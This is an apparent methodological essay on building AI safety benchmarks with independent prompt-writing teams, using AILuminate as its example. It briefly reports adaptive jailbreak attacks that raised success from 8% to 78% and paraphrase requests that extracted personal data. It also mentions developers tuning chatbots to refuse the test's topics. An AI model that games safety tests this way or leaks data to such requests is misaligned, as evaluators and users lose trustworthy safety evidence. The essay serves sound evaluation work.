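AILuminate version 1.0 has a crossed design. Each of its three suppliers spread its prompts evenly over 12 hazards and two imagined users, which makes 72 combinations of supplier, hazard and user, with about 167 official prompts in each. MLCommons could therefore compare suppliers without mistaking a difference in topic for a difference in writing.

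A comparison between suppliers could be fairly precise. If a chatbot fails 2% of the prompts overall, chance could make its failure rates on two suppliers' prompts differ by up to about 0.6 percentage points across all hazards, or about 2.1 points within one hazard. These margins would be wider if many prompts are variants of the same seed prompt, which the brief allowed within limits.

Ghosh and colleagues plot the prompts' embeddings by supplier but don't report scores by supplier. They leave all scores out of their paper because MLCommons publishes them on its website and may update them. The grading system they describe gives one overall grade and one for each hazard. Their suggestions for later versions include results by type of user and by jailbreaking technique, but not by supplier.

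They list among the main sources of uncertainty the possibility that a set of prompts suits some models better than others. But their error margins cover only the judge's mistakes, which they expect to matter most, and those margins alone can span more than one grade.

Because AILuminate's practice and official prompts come from one pool, comparing a model's results on them can reveal only part of a developer's preparation. Let F be the failure rate of a model that has had no preparation. Let s be the reduction from learning the suppliers' habits, and k the reduction from memorising particular practice prompts. Then, apart from chance,

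failure rate on official prompts = F − s

failure rate on practice prompts = F − s − k

The difference between the two is k because s cancels. A model that had learned the suppliers' style thoroughly but memorised no prompts would show no gap. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting, meaning good results that don't extend to new prompts. If the same suppliers wrote the reserve prompts, s cancels in that comparison too.

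Adding languages to a test doesn't necessarily add writers. Version 1.0 launched in English only, with French, Hindi and Simplified Chinese to follow, and the suppliers could produce the prompts in those languages by machine translation with human revision. Translation changes the wording but keeps the original writer's choice of topics and situations.

In a side project that comes closer to duplicate construction, MLCommons asked Tattle Civic Tech, an organisation in India, to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists, because the main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a layperson's understanding of the culture. A separate report compares Tattle's prompts with the suppliers' Hindi prompts. A full duplicate-construction experiment also requires running the same models on both sets.

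### A practical design

A new test could build in the comparison from the start:

1. Write a specification that sets out the topics, the kinds of user and the rules for judging responses.
2. Hire teams that share no staff, drafts or writing software, and have each team cover every topic.
3. Store codes with every item for the team, the person, the seed and any language model that helped.
4. Limit the share that any team or person can contribute.
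5. Keep some teams' items sealed until the final test.
6. Run every model on every item with the same judge, and report the results by team.
7. Decide in advance what to do if the teams' results disagree.

The specification determines how much the teams can decide for themselves. *Statistical methods for the determination of content validity* (Olagunju, 1987) notes that brief objectives leave too many decisions to the item writer. The item form is the other extreme, a fixed sentence with slots and a list of permitted words for each. Two teams that fill in the same item forms will almost certainly get similar scores, but only because neither could come up with anything new. Agreement between teams is therefore better evidence when the specification leaves the situations and wording open.

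If three suppliers draft their prompts with the same language model, they may be less independent than they look, and the test may in effect have one main writer. MLCommons required its suppliers to state whether a language model had generated or translated any part of a prompt. Its published list of ways a test can fail also suggests checking whether models that helped with the writing have an advantage and, if so, removing the items they wrote.

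Teams also lose independence when they revise their items against one of the models being compared. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software that revises an attack based on the model's responses. The attacks' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds, and techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others. Items developed this way may fit one model's weaknesses and miss those of the others.

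Teams that need to try out their items can use models outside the comparison. Deniz and colleagues used the answers of three small open models to give the generator feedback on which items were too easy or too hard. Replacing these models with three much stronger ones hardly changed the final safety ranking (Kendall's tau 0.93). The choice of trial models may therefore matter little if they are only used to filter items, though the rest of the pipeline stayed the same in this experiment.

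The code for each writer matters because one employee could write most of a supplier's prompts even if all suppliers contribute equal shares. The metadata Ghosh and colleagues list for each AILuminate prompt include the type of user and the original language, but no code for the writer.

Before testing, reviewers who don't know who wrote an item should check that it belongs under its topic. Olagunju compared ways of doing this by having teachers review a fourth-grade mathematics test. The teachers were more accurate when they rated an item's overall quality or matched it to a topic than when they rated it on several criteria, but the ratings on several criteria were more consistent.

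### Writers reserved for the final test

Items from reserved writers can show whether a model has learned the known writers' habits, which AILuminate's two prompt sets can't show. Nie and colleagues reserved some crowdworkers for the test set of their language-inference dataset. For a safety test, the reserved teams would work from the same specification as the others, and nobody outside the testing organisation would see their items until the developer had finished the model.

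Whenever testers hold out some writers' items, those items may be harder than the practice items, so testers also need reference models whose developers never had the practice items. The results in the table are invented.

| | Known teams' items | Reserved teams' items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 3% | 9% | 6 points |
| Reference models | 6% | 8% | 2 points |

The reserved items are about 2 points harder for models without preparation. The other 4 points of the new model's gap could come from familiarity with the known teams, or from an interaction in which the reserved items happen to hit a weakness that only the new model has. One reserved team isn't enough to tell which. If the extra gap appears with three or four reserved teams, familiarity becomes the more likely explanation.

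MLCommons now relies partly on rules to discourage techniques that raise scores without making a system correspondingly safer, such as tuning a chatbot to refuse the topics in the test. It checks compliance through technical measures and periodic declarations, and it can ban developers who break the rules. Reserved writers would add evidence that doesn't depend on a developer's honesty.

A reserved team is fully useful only once, because its style is no longer new after a developer has seen its items or detailed results on them. The next version of the test then needs other writers. One option is to move the reserved teams' items to the practice set after each round and recruit new teams.

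### Results by team and a rule for disagreement

A single grade can hide a large disagreement between suppliers. AILuminate grades most systems on the ratio of their failure rate to that of a reference model, which is the weaker of the two best-scoring small open models. A ratio of 0.5 or less is Very Good, a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is Good, and one from 1.5 up to 3 is Fair.

Suppose the reference model fails 3% of each supplier's prompts, and a new chatbot fails 0.5%, 0.7% and 4.8% of the prompts from three suppliers. The chatbot's average failure rate is 2%, or 0.67 times the reference rate, so its grade is Good. If each supplier's prompts were graded separately, it would get Very Good on the first two sets and Fair on the third. Dividing by the reference rate removes a supplier's general difficulty if that difficulty multiplies every model's failure rate by the same factor. It doesn't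 remove the interaction between supplier and model, such as the third supplier's prompts being unusually hard for this chatbot.

A report could give each model's failure rate and rank on each team's items, along with the average across teams. Readers could then see whether a model's lead depends on one team's items.

Testers should decide how to handle disagreement before they see any results, because afterwards they may be tempted to drop the team whose items embarrass a favoured model. Deniz and colleagues treat disagreement between two tests as a reason to investigate, since it doesn't by itself show whether the models or the tests are at fault. A rule for several teams could work like this:

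- If the gap between teams is within the range of chance, report the average.
- If it is larger, check that team's items for errors, near-duplicates and misjudged responses, and apply the same checks to the other teams' items.
- If the gap remains, compare the teams within each topic to find out where it arises.
- If it can't be explained, publish the range and don't rank models whose order depends on the team.

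How to handle an unexplained gap between teams' results depends on the purpose of the test. Someone deciding whether to release a model may reasonably use the worst result from any team, because a real attacker could find the same weakness. An estimate of how often ordinary users will get harmful responses needs an average, weighted by how common each kind of request is.

### When writers ought to differ

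Two competent writers can disagree without either making an error, because a construct such as privacy has several parts and they may emphasise different ones. Deniz and colleagues tested privacy with six ways of extracting personal data from a document. Requests to paraphrase the document extracted the data 93.9% of the time on average, compared with 14.9% for requests written as database queries.

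The gap was even wider for GPT-5, which leaked data in 93.4% of the paraphrasing tasks and in none of the database queries. If one writer devotes 80% of the items to paraphrasing and 20% to database queries, GPT-5 would leak data in about 75% of them. If another writer reverses the proportions, the rate would be about 19%. Both writers would have written valid privacy items, but the average of their results would depend on how many writers of each kind the tester hired.

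Not every difference between writers is bias, because their results can also differ when they cover the parts of a test in different proportions. To rule this out, test designers can name the parts in the specification, fix how many items each part gets, and compare writers within each part. If two writers' paraphrasing items still give very different results, the mix of parts can't be the reason.

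The parts of a category aren't always obvious beforehand. For AILuminate's suicide and self-harm category, specialists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab proposed sorting prompts by how strongly the user seems inclined to self-harm. If one writer imagined somebody in acute crisis and another imagined a curious student, their prompts would produce different scores, and testers who hadn't recorded the level of inclination would attribute the difference to the writers.

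Dividing a construct too finely brings back the problem with item forms, because writers can't add anything that the people who wrote the specification hadn't considered. A tester could reserve part of each team's quota, perhaps a fifth, for harms that fit the topic but none of its listed parts. The tester should report results on those items separately, since the teams will have chosen different harms. If several teams independently add the same kind of harm, it probably belongs in the next specification.

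### Costs and the writers' privacy

Every additional team costs money before it writes anything. For AILuminate, six people scored the proposals on five criteria, a seventh managed the process, and candidates went through two interviews. A tester with a fixed budget must therefore choose between more teams and more items from each. When the aim is to compare models, the number of items per team that gives the most precise result is

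√[(cost of adding a team / cost of an item) × (σ²(e) / σ²(MW))]

with the same two variances as in the reliability formula. The next table uses the made-up values from that example, 24.5² for σ²(e) and 4² for σ²(MW). It assumes that adding a team costs as much as 500 items and that the whole budget would pay for 12,000. The last column shows the typical error in a model's score relative to the other models.

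| Teams | Items from each | Total items | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,500 | 10,500 | 2.3 points |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1.4 points |
| 19 | About 130 | About 2,500 | 1.0 point |

Under these assumptions, 19 teams give the smallest error for the money, though they would write only 130 items, less than a quarter of what three teams would write. But that is only five or six items for each combination of AILuminate's 12 hazards and two kinds of user, too few to find out where the teams disagree. Eight teams would be a reasonable compromise. The best number depends heavily on the model-by-writer variance, which nobody has measured for human writers of safety tests, so it would be worth paying for a small pilot with a few teams first.

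Keeping records of who wrote each test item creates risks for the writers. Their work may include requests for nerve gas or sexual material about children, and someone who saw those requests next to a name could mistake them for real ones. A supplier can give each writer a random code and keep the list of names without sharing it with the testing organisation. Published reports can give results by team rather than by individual writer.

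Classifiers can often recognise a person's writing, so if testers release many items labelled with writer codes, others could identify a writer by comparing that person's items with their public posts. Testers can reduce this risk by running the per-writer analyses themselves and publishing only the results.

Information about writers' backgrounds is harder to protect, because a few details can identify someone in a small team. MLCommons lists the possibility that writers may favour the words and topics of their own demographic group. One remedy it lists is to record writers' demographics and draw more prompts from under-represented groups, but it did not adopt this for version 1.0. Leaving demographics unrecorded gives writers some privacy but makes it harder to check for this bias. A compromise is to collect broad categories, such as region and first language, and report them only for groups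 large enough to hide any one person.

The identity of the reserved teams also has to stay secret until the final test, or a developer could prepare for them by studying their earlier work.
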